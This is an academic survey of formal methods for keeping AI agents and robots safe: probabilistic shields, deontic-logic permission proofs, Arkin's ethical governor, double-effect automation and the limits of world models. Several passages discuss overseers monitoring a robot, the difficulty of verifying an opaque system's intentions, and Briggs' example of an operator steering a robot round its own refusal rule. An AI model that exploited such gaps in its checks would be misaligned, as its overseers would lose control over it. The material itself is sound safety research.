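Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also drop the requirement that the designer know the probabilities. Their program samples every action in every state of a simulator and calculates an interval for each transition probability. The shield then uses the worst probabilities within those intervals. At the 95 per cent confidence level used in their experiments, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that at least one true probability lies outside its interval. If they all lie inside, every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit.

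This guarantee requires a finite description of the states that matter for safety and enough samples to make the intervals narrow. With too few samples, the program may be unable to construct a shield. A transition that never occurs in the samples may still be possible, so the designer must know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

In the experiments, shields based on intervals met the required safety level, while shields based on single best estimates often missed it when there were few samples. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes per run, averaged over three runs, so the experiments can reveal large failures but can't measure a small risk precisely. The agent also needs a simulator or earlier data in which somebody has already tried the dangerous actions.

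*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probabilities while the agent trains. It assumes the designer knows which transitions are possible. Every 1,000 episodes, a program updates the estimates and computes a new shield. By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can still keep the estimated worst-case risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5 per cent. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

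They tested this in five simulated environments with about 200 to 2,000 states each, and repeated each configuration 100 times. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that may lead to an unsafe state, then follows its chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows how the final policies performed when the shield looked different distances ahead.

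| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40.1% | 9.57 | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 125 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 2.7% | 5.21 |

In crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield, because it still let the agent take the dangerous road. The pump has the same problem on a smaller scale when it starts at level 2. The winning region in the original construction covers violations at any distance, but the designer of a lookahead shield has to guess how far ahead the danger lies. In gravity, looking further ahead steadily reduced the risk, but the agent lost most of its reward.

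An episode's total risk can exceed the 5 per cent limit because the shield calculates only future risk from the current state and leaves out the risk that the agent has already taken. In an aircraft collision-avoidance environment, about 8 per cent of episodes were unsafe, regardless of how far ahead the shield calculated risk. There the shield mostly had to fall back on the least risky actions available.

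A cautious shield blocks actions it has too little data about, which prevents the agent from collecting the data that might show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action 5 per cent of the time without checking it against the shield, which makes training riskier.

Other researchers try to work without a complete model. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) use a critic, a learned estimate of future cost, to decide which actions fit within the agent's risk budget. They prove a bound on the expected cost during training, but the bound depends on how accurate the critic is. It also applies only to the average, so individual runs can exceed it.

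Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, address the problem of looking too few steps ahead. They train a critic to estimate the probability that the agent will safely complete a whole "option", a course of action lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and the agents performed just as well. The evidence is experimental, and the method relies on a learned estimate of danger instead of a model that someone can check in advance.

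## Proving that an action is permitted before acting

A shield enforces a rule about the state of the world, such as a limit on the water level in a tank. Many workplace rules instead specify what a person, such as a nurse, must do, may do and must not do. Some of these rules apply only after somebody has failed in another duty. Logicians write such rules in deontic logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.

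Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that a robot should perform an action only if a program can prove the action permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. The robot should also perform every relevant obligatory action, except where obligations tie or conflict. They preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every test so far and still fail the next one.

### What the program reasons from

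The premises come from three sets of formulas:

- The ethical code contains the rules themselves. In a hospital, it would classify medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.
- The domain facts describe the place where the robot works, such as the hospital's floor plan.
- The general axioms state truths that have nothing to do with ethics, such as the rules of arithmetic and the order of moments in time.

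Suppose the code permits a robot to give a patient a painkiller if a doctor has prescribed it and the last dose was at least four hours ago. The domain facts include the prescription, the last dose at 8 a.m. and the current time, 1 p.m. With the axioms of arithmetic, a program can prove that five hours have passed and that the robot may give the next dose. If the time of the last dose is missing from the records, the program can't prove that the next dose is permitted, so the robot must not give it, even though nothing in the code forbids it.

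The code therefore has to cover harmless actions too. If it has no rule about opening curtains, the robot cannot prove that it may open one. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this and say that a real code would assign every basic action in the robot's repertoire to one of the ethical categories.

This approach doesn't favour any particular ethical theory. A hospital could set painkiller doses by weighing benefits and harms, as a utilitarian would, and still apply an absolute rule to mercy killing. Human overseers choose the code and step in when the automated methods produce no answer. The robot then pauses while the overseers investigate, using software that can query theorem provers and programs that search for counter-models.

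The overseers have to understand the proofs, so Bringsjord and colleagues recommend natural deduction, a format close to the way mathematicians argue. For example, one can prove a claim by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction. Many automated provers instead use resolution, a format few people can read.

Suspending the robot can cause harm, though. If a robot stops to consult its overseers just before giving a patient pain relief, the patient has to wait. Such a delay is one of the two harms in the example Bringsjord and colleagues use to illustrate their method.

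### Two robots in intensive care

The example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was 14 years in the future when the paper was written. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should gradually come off it as she recovers. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but needs a very expensive drug for extreme pain. R1 could end H1's life support without authorisation to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 could delay H2's drug to save the hospital money.

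The most common deontic logic can express that H2 ought to receive the drug, but not which robot ought to provide it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic from the philosopher John Horty that includes agents. In this logic, Ought(R2, P) means that R2 ought to see to it that P. A second operator, written here as Does(R2, P), means that R2 sees to it that P.

Of the four candidate codes, J and J\* are harsh utilitarian codes, and O and O\* are closer to common sense. J\* includes J and adds a duty for the other robot, and O\* extends O in the same way. The table shows what each code requires and what follows if the robots obey it.

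| Code | What R1 ought to do | What R2 ought to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | (no rule) | life support ends; the drug may or may not be late |
| O | (no rule) | give the drug on time | the drug is on time; life support may or may not end |
| J\* | end life support | delay the drug | both harms |
| O\* | maintain life support | give the drug on time | neither harm |

The designers also rate the four possible outcomes. The best is that neither harm occurs. A late drug alone is bad, the end of life support alone is worse, and both together are worst. The program then supposes each code in turn and tries to prove that the best outcome will occur. It succeeds only for O\*:

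1. O\* includes O, so R2 ought to give the drug on time.
2. O\* adds that R1 ought to maintain life support.
3. The robots meet these obligations, so both things happen.
4. By the designers' rating, this is the best outcome.

Step 3 is an assumption. Formally, it covers only "stringent" obligations, which a robot ought to see to it that it has. Bringsjord and colleagues leave overseers to establish the principle using interactive software. The example therefore shows what would happen if the robots obeyed their code, but doesn't prove that they will.

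People also write both the codes and the ratings by hand. If they rated the outcome with both harms as the best, the same procedure would select J\*. The proof shows that a code agrees with the designers' ratings, but it cannot justify the code or the ratings. A failed proof can still expose an omission. An overseer might approve O because it contains nothing objectionable, but the failed proof would reveal that O has no rule against ending H1's life support.

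### Chisholm's paradox

The hospital example assumes that everybody meets their obligations. Bringsjord and colleagues recognise that the people who work with robots will sometimes fail to, and that a robot then needs to know what to do next. This is difficult even to express in standard deontic logic, the common logic without agents. It has one new operator, where Ought(P) means that P ought to be the case. P is forbidden if Ought(¬P) is true and permitted if it is not. The logic has three axioms:

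- A1: every tautology, meaning every formula that is true because of its logical form alone, such as "P or not P".
- A2: Ought(P → Q) → (Ought(P) → Ought(Q)). If it ought to be that P brings Q with it, and P ought to be the case, then Q ought to be the case.
- A3: Ought(P) → ¬Ought(¬P). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

It also has two rules of inference. From P and P → Q, a program may infer Q. If it can prove P from the axioms alone, it may infer Ought(P). The second rule applies only to logical truths because otherwise a program could infer from a patient being in pain that she ought to be in pain.

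In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation that this logic cannot represent. In the version from Bringsjord and colleagues, s means that a surgeon called Jones performs a lifesaving operation, and t means that he tells the patient he is going to perform it:

1. Ought(s). Jones ought to operate.
2. Ought(s → t). It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to.
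3. ¬s → Ought(¬t). If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
4. ¬s. He doesn't operate.

All four statements could easily be true in a real hospital. But a program can derive a contradiction from them:

5. By A2, statement 2 implies Ought(s) → Ought(t).
6. With statement 1, this gives Ought(t). Jones ought to tell the patient.
7. Statements 3 and 4 give Ought(¬t). Jones ought not to tell the patient.
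8. By A3, line 6 implies ¬Ought(¬t), which contradicts line 7.

This would be disastrous for a robot that acts on proofs. In classical logic, every formula follows from a contradiction, so the program could prove that ending H1's life support is permissible. An accurate record that a surgeon failed in his duty is enough to cause this, even if nobody has written a bad rule or entered a false fact.

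### Duties that arise after a violation

Statement 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only when somebody has violated another one. Such duties are common and include apologising, paying fines and repairing damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* surveys attempts to formalise them, starting with quick fixes that do not work.

One way to remove the formal contradiction is to delete axiom A3, but the program can still derive both Ought(t) and Ought(¬t). For any statement r, the formula t → (¬t → r) is a tautology, so the second rule of inference makes it obligatory. Applying A2 twice then gives Ought(r). Since r can be any statement, everything is both obligatory and forbidden.

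Another way to avoid the contradiction is to rewrite one of the conditional duties, but either rewrite makes the duty empty. Statement 2 could become s → Ought(t), but this is true simply because Jones does not operate, and so is "If Jones operates, he ought to sing." Statement 3 could become Ought(¬s → ¬t), but this follows from the duty to operate, and so does the opposite instruction, Ought(¬s → t).

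Many later logics have a separate operator for conditional duties, which can be written Ought(B | A) and means that B ought to be the case given A. These logics then need a rule for when a program may drop the condition and conclude that B ought to be the case, a step logicians call "detachment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* explains that the contradiction comes from two detachments, one in line 6 that relies on what Jones ought to do and one in line 7 that relies on what he actually does.

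Logics that include time can distinguish these. Suppose that on Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and that you always see her on Saturday. On Monday you ought to keep the promise and have nothing to apologise for. If Friday passes and you haven't helped her, you can no longer keep the promise, and you ought to apologise on Saturday. *On Chisholm's paradox* draws the general lesson that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can still reach, not on a perfect one.

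This works well for promises because the apology comes after the violation. But Jones has to decide what to tell his patient before the operation, while he can still perform it. A logic that applies contrary-to-duty obligations only once the violation is settled seems to require him to announce an operation he will not carry out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that these logics have difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations that do not involve time.

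Other solutions have their own problems. Carmo and Jones (2002) distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. In their system, you ideally ought to keep your promise, but as soon as you decide not to, your actual obligation is to apologise. This happens even if you could still change your mind, which makes it too easy to escape a duty. Bonevac (1998) uses defeasible rules, which hold unless other information overrides them. But this treats the duty that follows from the promise as overridden when you have violated it. A robot should be able to tell the difference, because somebody has to answer for a duty only if it was violated.

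Adding agents to the logic, as Horty does, is not enough either. Suppose a car's doors ought to be closed, and if they are open, a warning light ought to come on. The second requirement is a contrary-to-duty obligation, but it isn't obvious that anybody has that obligation. A logic in which every duty belongs to an agent would have to treat the car or its warning system as that agent.

*Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts (2014)* concludes that half a century of work produced no definitive solution because the paradox combines several separate problems. Choosing a deontic logic for a robot is therefore an ethical decision, since two logics applied to the same rules and facts can lead to different conclusions about what Jones should tell his patient.

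### How long a proof can take

A more expressive logic also makes proofs harder to find. In propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, a program can always decide whether one formula follows from others, though it may take a very long time. First-order logic can state a rule about every patient without naming each one, but no program can always decide whether a first-order formula follows from others. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may never end if there is none.

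The logic in the hospital example is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a formula is provable. But Bringsjord and colleagues say that even Asimov's First Law requires a more expressive logic. Their formula for it covers every state of affairs that might injure a human, while the hospital example includes only two actions. So the example does not show that a program could reason quickly enough with a rule as general as Asimov's.

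They offer several replies to worries about speed. They estimate that the code, the facts and the axioms for one domain would total no more than about four million formulas, and say that programs could already reason over that many fast enough. Theorem provers were also improving every year. Finally, they expect ethical reasoning to be less demanding than controlling robots' perception and movement in real time, which other researchers were using logic to do.

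The number of formulas is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a proof, however. A search can run forever with only a few axioms, and a prover can answer an easy question quickly in a huge database if it finds the few formulas that matter. A designer can set a time limit and treat an unfinished search as a failure to find a proof. This stops the robot from taking actions it cannot justify, but the robot may also fail to take an action it has a duty to perform.

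### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed a narrower check for military robots in a project that ended around 2010. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that his "ethical governor" is a separate component at the end of an existing control system. The governor grants or denies permission when the robot is about to fire.

The constraints come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for a particular mission. The robot must not fire at civilians or people who are surrendering, fire from outside a designated zone, or destroy cultural property such as a mosque or a church. It also has to estimate the damage to the surroundings and choose a weapon that does no more damage than necessary. A human decides how important the target is, because the permissible damage depends on that.

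Most of this work used ordinary first-order logic, and Arkin said that deontic logic "may or may not matter". He did not try to formalise all the laws of war. He recommended using such robots only for narrow tasks, like clearing a building, and only in wars between states, because he considered the robots' behaviour harder to predict in a counter-insurgency. The governor was tested in simulations and was never meant to be deployed.

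Arkin also kept the robot from learning during a mission, in case it began to generalise about whom it could attack. The one exception makes the robot more cautious. If an attack causes more damage than predicted, a component that Arkin compares to guilt makes the robot less likely to fire again in similar circumstances, until eventually it stops firing at all. Learning therefore only reduces what the robot does, as with Gordon's agents that learn only by removing behaviour.

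Arkin's group later adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease, who can lose facial expression, which may harm their relationships with their carers. Its rules came from occupational therapy guides. The robot intervenes if, for example, the patient and the carer start shouting at each other. Arkin said the hard part was recognising when somebody's dignity was at stake, which no rule in the governor can do by itself.

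### Automating the doctrine of double effect

A ban on all harm is of little use when every option harms somebody. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote a program that applies an old principle for such cases. An action with both good and bad effects is permissible under this doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
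- The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- The agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

The program leaves out the last condition, which would require reasoning about what the agent would prefer in circumstances that do not exist.

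They tested it on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing a person in front of it. Each action kills one person to save two, so the difference in whether they are permitted has to come from the condition about means.

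To check that condition, the program deletes every formula that mentions the person who would die and tries again to derive that the other two survive. If the agent switches the trolley, they survive whether or not anybody is on the other track, so the death is a side effect. If the agent pushes a person, deleting that person leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so the death is a means. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this test "far from perfect". It can give odd results when the same object is involved in both effects.

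Each version used fewer than 40 formulas, and the calculations for both took a little over four seconds in total. A test with four million formulas would be far larger. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) applied the method to guns that lock themselves. A laptop took less than a second to prove that an attacker's gun must lock, and three seconds to prove that a gun used to save four police officers from the attacker must not lock. In their design, a gun stays locked unless the program can prove that an exception applies, so an officer under fire could have to wait three seconds to shoot, which is a long time in that situation.

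The condition about intentions is harder to satisfy. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them also aims to kill dogs whenever it can. Only the car without that aim complies with the doctrine, although both cars do the same thing. To check compliance, a program therefore needs information about the system's intentions as well as its behaviour.

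Intentions can be read from a classical planner, whose goal is an explicit formula, but not from a system that only takes in sensor readings and puts out actions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that such a system would be impossible to verify, and that asking it about its intentions would mean trusting it to answer honestly. The self-locking gun has an even harder task, because it has to establish the intentions of the person holding it. The 2017 program also cannot represent uncertainty, so it cannot weigh a small chance of one harm against a large chance of another.

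### Checking in advance that an agent chooses the least bad plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) formally verified the program that chooses actions, instead of proving each action permissible at run time. Their agent explicitly represents its beliefs, goals and the plans it has committed to. Designers give it an ethical policy that distinguishes better plans from worse ones. They then verified that, given its beliefs, the agent always selects the most ethical plan available.

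This approach handles conflicts between rules by ranking plans, much as Weld and Etzioni ranked safety above tidiness. If every plan breaks a rule, a robot that needs a proof of permission has to stop, but an agent that ranks plans can still choose the best one. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had already built such an agent for an unmanned aircraft, which may not be able to stop. They verified that the agent acts unethically only when none of its other options is more ethical.

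The guarantee is therefore weaker. The best available plan may still be terrible, and the agent may choose the wrong plan if one of its beliefs is false. The verification also does not check whether the ethical policy itself is sound. But the designers do the verification before the robot starts, so the robot does not have to search for a proof during an emergency.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, also applied verification to a governor, a separate component that predicts the consequences of the robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. An engineer can therefore combine the two approaches by using a governor to filter actions at run time and verifying in advance that it filters them correctly.

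### Conflicting reports and learned facts

A robot may also receive contradictory facts, for example when one sensor reports that a room is empty and another reports a person in it. A classical prover could again derive any conclusion from these reports. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes a program that weighs the arguments for and against a claim by their strength and withdraws a conclusion if better evidence arrives. The robot can then reach a decision despite the conflict, but with less certainty than a deductive proof from agreed facts would provide.

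In the same paper, Bringsjord and colleagues consider where to put the ethical check. Engineers could add safeguards only to obviously dangerous capabilities, which is quick, but the robot could still do harm in ways nobody foresaw. They recommend building the check into the robot's operating system, so that every other program has to comply with it. They also continue to favour highly expressive logics, and want their provers to attempt problems that no program can solve in every case.

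In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose that designers write ethical principles in logic and derive a "test proposition" for each planned action, a factual statement that must be true for the action to be ethical. Observation or machine learning then determines whether the statement is true. The paper argues that a system should not learn the principles themselves from human behaviour, because how people behave does not establish how they ought to behave, and the data would include their prejudices.

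Suppose a hospital robot plans to use the emergency lift whenever it is in a hurry. One ethical principle concerns whether an agent could still act on its reasons if everyone else acted on them too. The test proposition might be that the lift would still be fast if every robot in a hurry used it. The hospital can investigate this with data on lift traffic. The robot's ethical principle stays explicit even if a neural network estimates whether the proposition is true. But a wrong estimate can lead the robot to approve an unethical action, so logic alone no longer guarantees that an approved action is ethical.

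### When nobody can state the code

All of these methods need somebody to say what counts as ethical. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that their approach is "impotent" if humans cannot formulate a code for the robot in question. They recommend that engineers not deploy robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. This recommendation rules out some uses of robots, however fast the prover is.

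Even a clear statement may not settle what to verify. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask which properties a system that reasons about ethics should have, given that some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They argue that collecting values from the people affected is not enough to guarantee that the system is correct. They identify two broad categories of ethical property in their earlier work and call on other researchers to study the question more systematically.

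## What the world model leaves out

When a program proves that a robot obeys a rule, the proof applies to the world model, so it protects people only where the model matches the world. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) illustrates this with a false alarm on 5 October 1960. The American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States, but its radar signals were being reflected by the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

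Smith sees no reason to think that a proof of the system's correctness would have exposed the problem. Such a proof shows that any machine that follows the program will do what the specification requires. Engineers write both the program and the specification in terms of the same model, so if the model omits the moon, the program can meet its specification and still mistake the moon for missiles. Smith would call what the proof establishes "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". Testing in simulation has the same limit, because engineers build the simulator from a model too.

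Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later took a similar view. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

The safest version of the kitchen robot has a cut-off that turns off the stove the instant the last adult leaves. A model checker can prove that this robot's stove is never on while no adult is in the kitchen. The proof is valid, but the stove can still stay on unattended in the ways described below.

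### What the sensors measure

The rule applies to adults, but the robot can only respond to what its sensors detect. Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, gives an extreme example in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of her research centre, CRASAR. A researcher told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people, but the robot was avoiding heat sources, which included people because they are warm.

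Suppose the kitchen robot detected adults in the same way. A lit stove gives off heat, so as soon as the robot turned it on, the sensor would report an adult in the kitchen. The robot's records would show no violations, even if the house were empty.

Using heat to detect people is less dangerous in a robot that only has to avoid collisions. If that robot mistakes a radiator for a person, it makes a detour, whereas the kitchen robot may leave a child alone with a lit stove. The designer therefore has to work out which kind of error is dangerous for each rule, and a sensor that suits one rule may not suit another.

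Smith describes a similar mismatch at traffic lights. Detectors under the road sense metal as a proxy for a waiting vehicle, and cyclists often have trouble triggering them because a bicycle contains too little iron. The lights can work exactly as specified and still not change for a waiting cyclist.

Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, examined Asimov's laws in a 2009 article. They considered the First Law moot because robots could not infallibly recognise humans, perceive their intentions or interpret a scene. Commercial face-recognition software made errors even when people stood in a fixed position, and many robots detected people by heat or motion, which worked only in constrained settings. Learned perception has improved greatly since then, but its output is still an estimate.

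Murphy and Woods also draw on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warnings about literal-minded machines, which cannot detect whether their world model describes the world they are in. Smith reports a case in which an operator had loaded a computer with a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack. The computer then automatically went into service when the main machine developed a problem. Every missile on the tape fitted the model of an attack, and for some tense moments people took the simulation for a real one.

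### What the words mean

Even if a camera identifies everyone in the kitchen without error, the designer still has to decide who counts as an adult and what counts as being in the kitchen. Is a seventeen-year-old babysitter an adult? Is a father in the kitchen if he stands in the doorway with his back to the stove?

The legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, considers a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart says that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic can't settle these cases, because somebody must decide whether roller skates are vehicles before a deduction can begin. That decision needs other reasons, such as what the rule ought to achieve.

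Philosophers call this feature of language "open texture". Zeifert (2020) explains in *Rethinking Hart* that Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945 and Hart used it in a 1961 book. Waismann's examples were bizarre, such as a cat that later grew to a gigantic size. He argued that nobody can foresee every circumstance in which a word might have to apply, so even a word that seems precise now could become unclear. Hart's examples are ordinary things that the rule's author could have considered but didn't. Zeifert regards the difference as one of degree.

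A designer can replace the word "adult" with a list of names, which a program can check without doubt. But in writing the list, the designer decides the doubtful cases in advance, without seeing them, whereas a judge applying the park rule can examine the roller skates before deciding.

A rule can give the wrong result even in a core case. Schauer (2008) recounts the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's reply to Hart. Fuller imagined patriots who wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe the rule was meant to keep out a memorial. The kitchen rule can err in the opposite direction, by allowing too much. If Maria faints beside the stove, an adult is certainly in the kitchen, so the stove may stay on under the rule.

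"Harm" is even harder to define in a way a program can test. Gordon's substitute, never deleting a user's file, is testable only because it leaves out most of what people mean by harm. The table shows what three such substitutes miss and what they needlessly forbid.

| What people want | What the program checks | A harmful case it misses | A harmless case it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users keep their work | The agent never deletes a file | The agent overwrites a thesis with a blank page | The agent deletes a duplicate |
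| The stove hurts nobody | The stove is never on while no adult is in the kitchen | The only adult is asleep at the table | An adult watches the stove through a serving hatch |
| The robot injures nobody | The robot keeps away from heat sources | The robot hits somebody in a thick, cold coat | The robot brings somebody hot tea |

A designer who notices one of these gaps can add a condition, but that may not be enough. Smith gives the example of a program that should factor a number C, with a specification that asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. The programmer then forbids 1 as a factor, and the next version returns −1 and −14. In arithmetic, the programmer can rule out such answers fairly quickly, but a designer trying to specify "harm" has no obvious point at which to stop adding conditions.

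Whether an action is harmful may also depend on the circumstances. In an article for The Conversation, researchers who build robots that can reject commands discuss a child who tells a robot to throw a ball. Throwing it to another child is a game. A ball thrown out of a window might land harmlessly in a yard, or it might land in a busy street and make a driver swerve and crash. A child could also pretend to play catch in front of an open window and then duck so the ball flies out. The robot's arm might make the same movement each time, so a list of forbidden movements could not separate the harmless throws from the dangerous ones. The robot would need information about the window, the street and the child's intentions. The researchers say their programs are still a long way from handling such cases.

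### What an action leaves unchanged

Even with settled predicates, the model has to specify what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Suppose the designer writes one formula to specify that the stove is on after the robot switches it on, and another to specify that a pan is on the worktop after the robot fetches it. If an adult is in the kitchen when the robot fetches the pan, neither formula implies that an adult is still there afterward.

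A program can't derive the seemingly obvious answer from these formulas, because they don't rule out the possibility that fetching a pan makes adults disappear. The designer could rule this out by adding a formula that logicians call a frame axiom, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains why this solution is unsatisfactory. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a model with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such axioms. A kitchen with 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000.

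In its narrow sense, the frame problem is how to describe the effects of actions in logic without writing out everything each action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 while working with the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions turn one situation into another.

If a robot acts only when it can prove that an action is allowed, missing frame axioms make it fail to act rather than act dangerously. After any action, the program can't prove that an adult is still present, so the robot never turns on the stove.

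Ray Reiter offered a compact solution in 1991. The paper's title, which the bibliography of University at Buffalo's *The Situation Calculus* gives in full, describes it as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". Reiter's method uses one successor-state axiom for each property, in place of a separate axiom for each pair of an action and a property. For a property F and an action a, it has the form:

F holds after a ↔ (a makes F true) ∨ (F held before a ∧ ¬(a makes F false))

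The designer replaces the two phrases about a with the actions and conditions that change F. For the presence of an adult in the kitchen, treating people's movements as actions too, this gives:

adult present after a ↔ (a = an adult enters) ∨ (adult present before a ∧ a ≠ the last adult leaves)

Fetching a pan is a different event from the last adult leaving, so if an adult was present before, one is still present afterwards. The same axiom covers wiping the table, opening the fridge and every other action. The model needs about 200 axioms for its properties instead of nearly 10,000 frame axioms.

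This solves the problem of writing down the non-effects, at least for actions with a single predictable result and no indirect effects. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that a program may still have to infer, property by property, that nothing has changed. Thielscher's "state update axioms" address this separate inference problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the narrow frame problem is now "more-or-less solved". Anyone who argues that formal safety rules fail because of the frame problem must therefore mean something else by the term.

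But the solution has a drawback that matters for safety. A successor-state axiom contains "if and only if", so it rules out any cause that isn't listed. Suppose the robot burns some oil and the smoke drives Maria out of the kitchen. If the designer didn't list this effect, a program with the successor-state axiom can prove that she is still there, which is false, whereas a program without frame axioms can't prove anything about where she is.

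Brachman and Levesque (2005) list several limitations of the basic situation calculus. It allows only known actions and no hidden events from outside, and it can't express how long an action takes or allow two actions to happen at once. A model of the kitchen written in it would therefore have to leave out the case where Maria walks out while the robot's hand is on the switch.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned the idea behind all such solutions, that most things stay the same when something happens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, so the idea is true only for suitably chosen predicates. Fridgeons are contrived, but a similar difficulty arises with predicates that people care about. "Maria is in the kitchen" usually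 stays true while the robot works, but "Maria is supervising the stove" can become false whenever her phone rings. The owners want the second condition, but a designer is likely to choose the first because it is easier to sense and predict.

### What an action causes indirectly

The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects. If the robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too. If it wipes a stove with touch controls, the cloth may switch the stove on. If it announces that a parcel has arrived, the only adult may go to the front door.

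A designer can write these effects into the description of each action, as Weld and Etzioni required, or give the program general laws for deriving them. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, takes the second approach. The model contains constraints that every possible state must satisfy and causal relationships that determine which change triggers which. For example, the constraint behind the kitchen's cut-off is that if the stove is on, an adult is present, and the causal relationship is that the absence of adults causes the stove to go off.

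1. The stove is on, and the last adult leaves. The direct effect is that no adult is present.
2. In the resulting state, the stove is on and no adult is present. This violates the constraint, so the program treats it as an intermediate step.
3. The program applies the causal relationship. The stove goes off, the constraint holds again, and the program accepts the new state.

The model needs the causal relationship as well as the constraint. If the designer enters the constraint but forgets to describe the cut-off, the program finds no acceptable state after the last adult leaves. On Thielscher's account, this means the event has a hidden precondition that isn't met, so the last adult cannot leave while the stove is on. A model checker would find no violation in this model, but only because Maria can't leave the kitchen with the stove on. The same thing would happen if the designer entered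 the constraint for a stove that had no cut-off.

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, shows how unlisted effects can defeat even a very simple rule. A robot stands in a room with several towers of soda cans. It must not knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator, and the red tower belongs to someone who is absent. The robot can apply a rule this simple perfectly, so any failure must come from the information it receives.

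When the operator tells the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and the robot drives into the cans. The world model does not include the fact that going straight can knock down a tower. A designer can add that effect, but the robot might still hit a red tower hidden behind another one, or topple a neighbouring tower into it. Each new ability, such as throwing or repainting, adds more ways to get round the rule. For example, if the robot identifies owners by colour, the operator could have it repaint the red tower first.

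Briggs presents this as a thought experiment, not a test of a real robot. It is still a strong example because the rule involves no moral disagreement or difficult words.

### What can prevent an action from working

Suppose the kitchen robot's owners accept the weaker rule, which gives the robot ten seconds to turn off the stove after the last adult leaves. The proof that the robot meets this deadline depends on the action "switch off" succeeding. The designer could go on indefinitely listing reasons it might fail, such as a greasy knob, a dishwasher door blocking the robot's path, a flat battery or a child holding the robot's arm.

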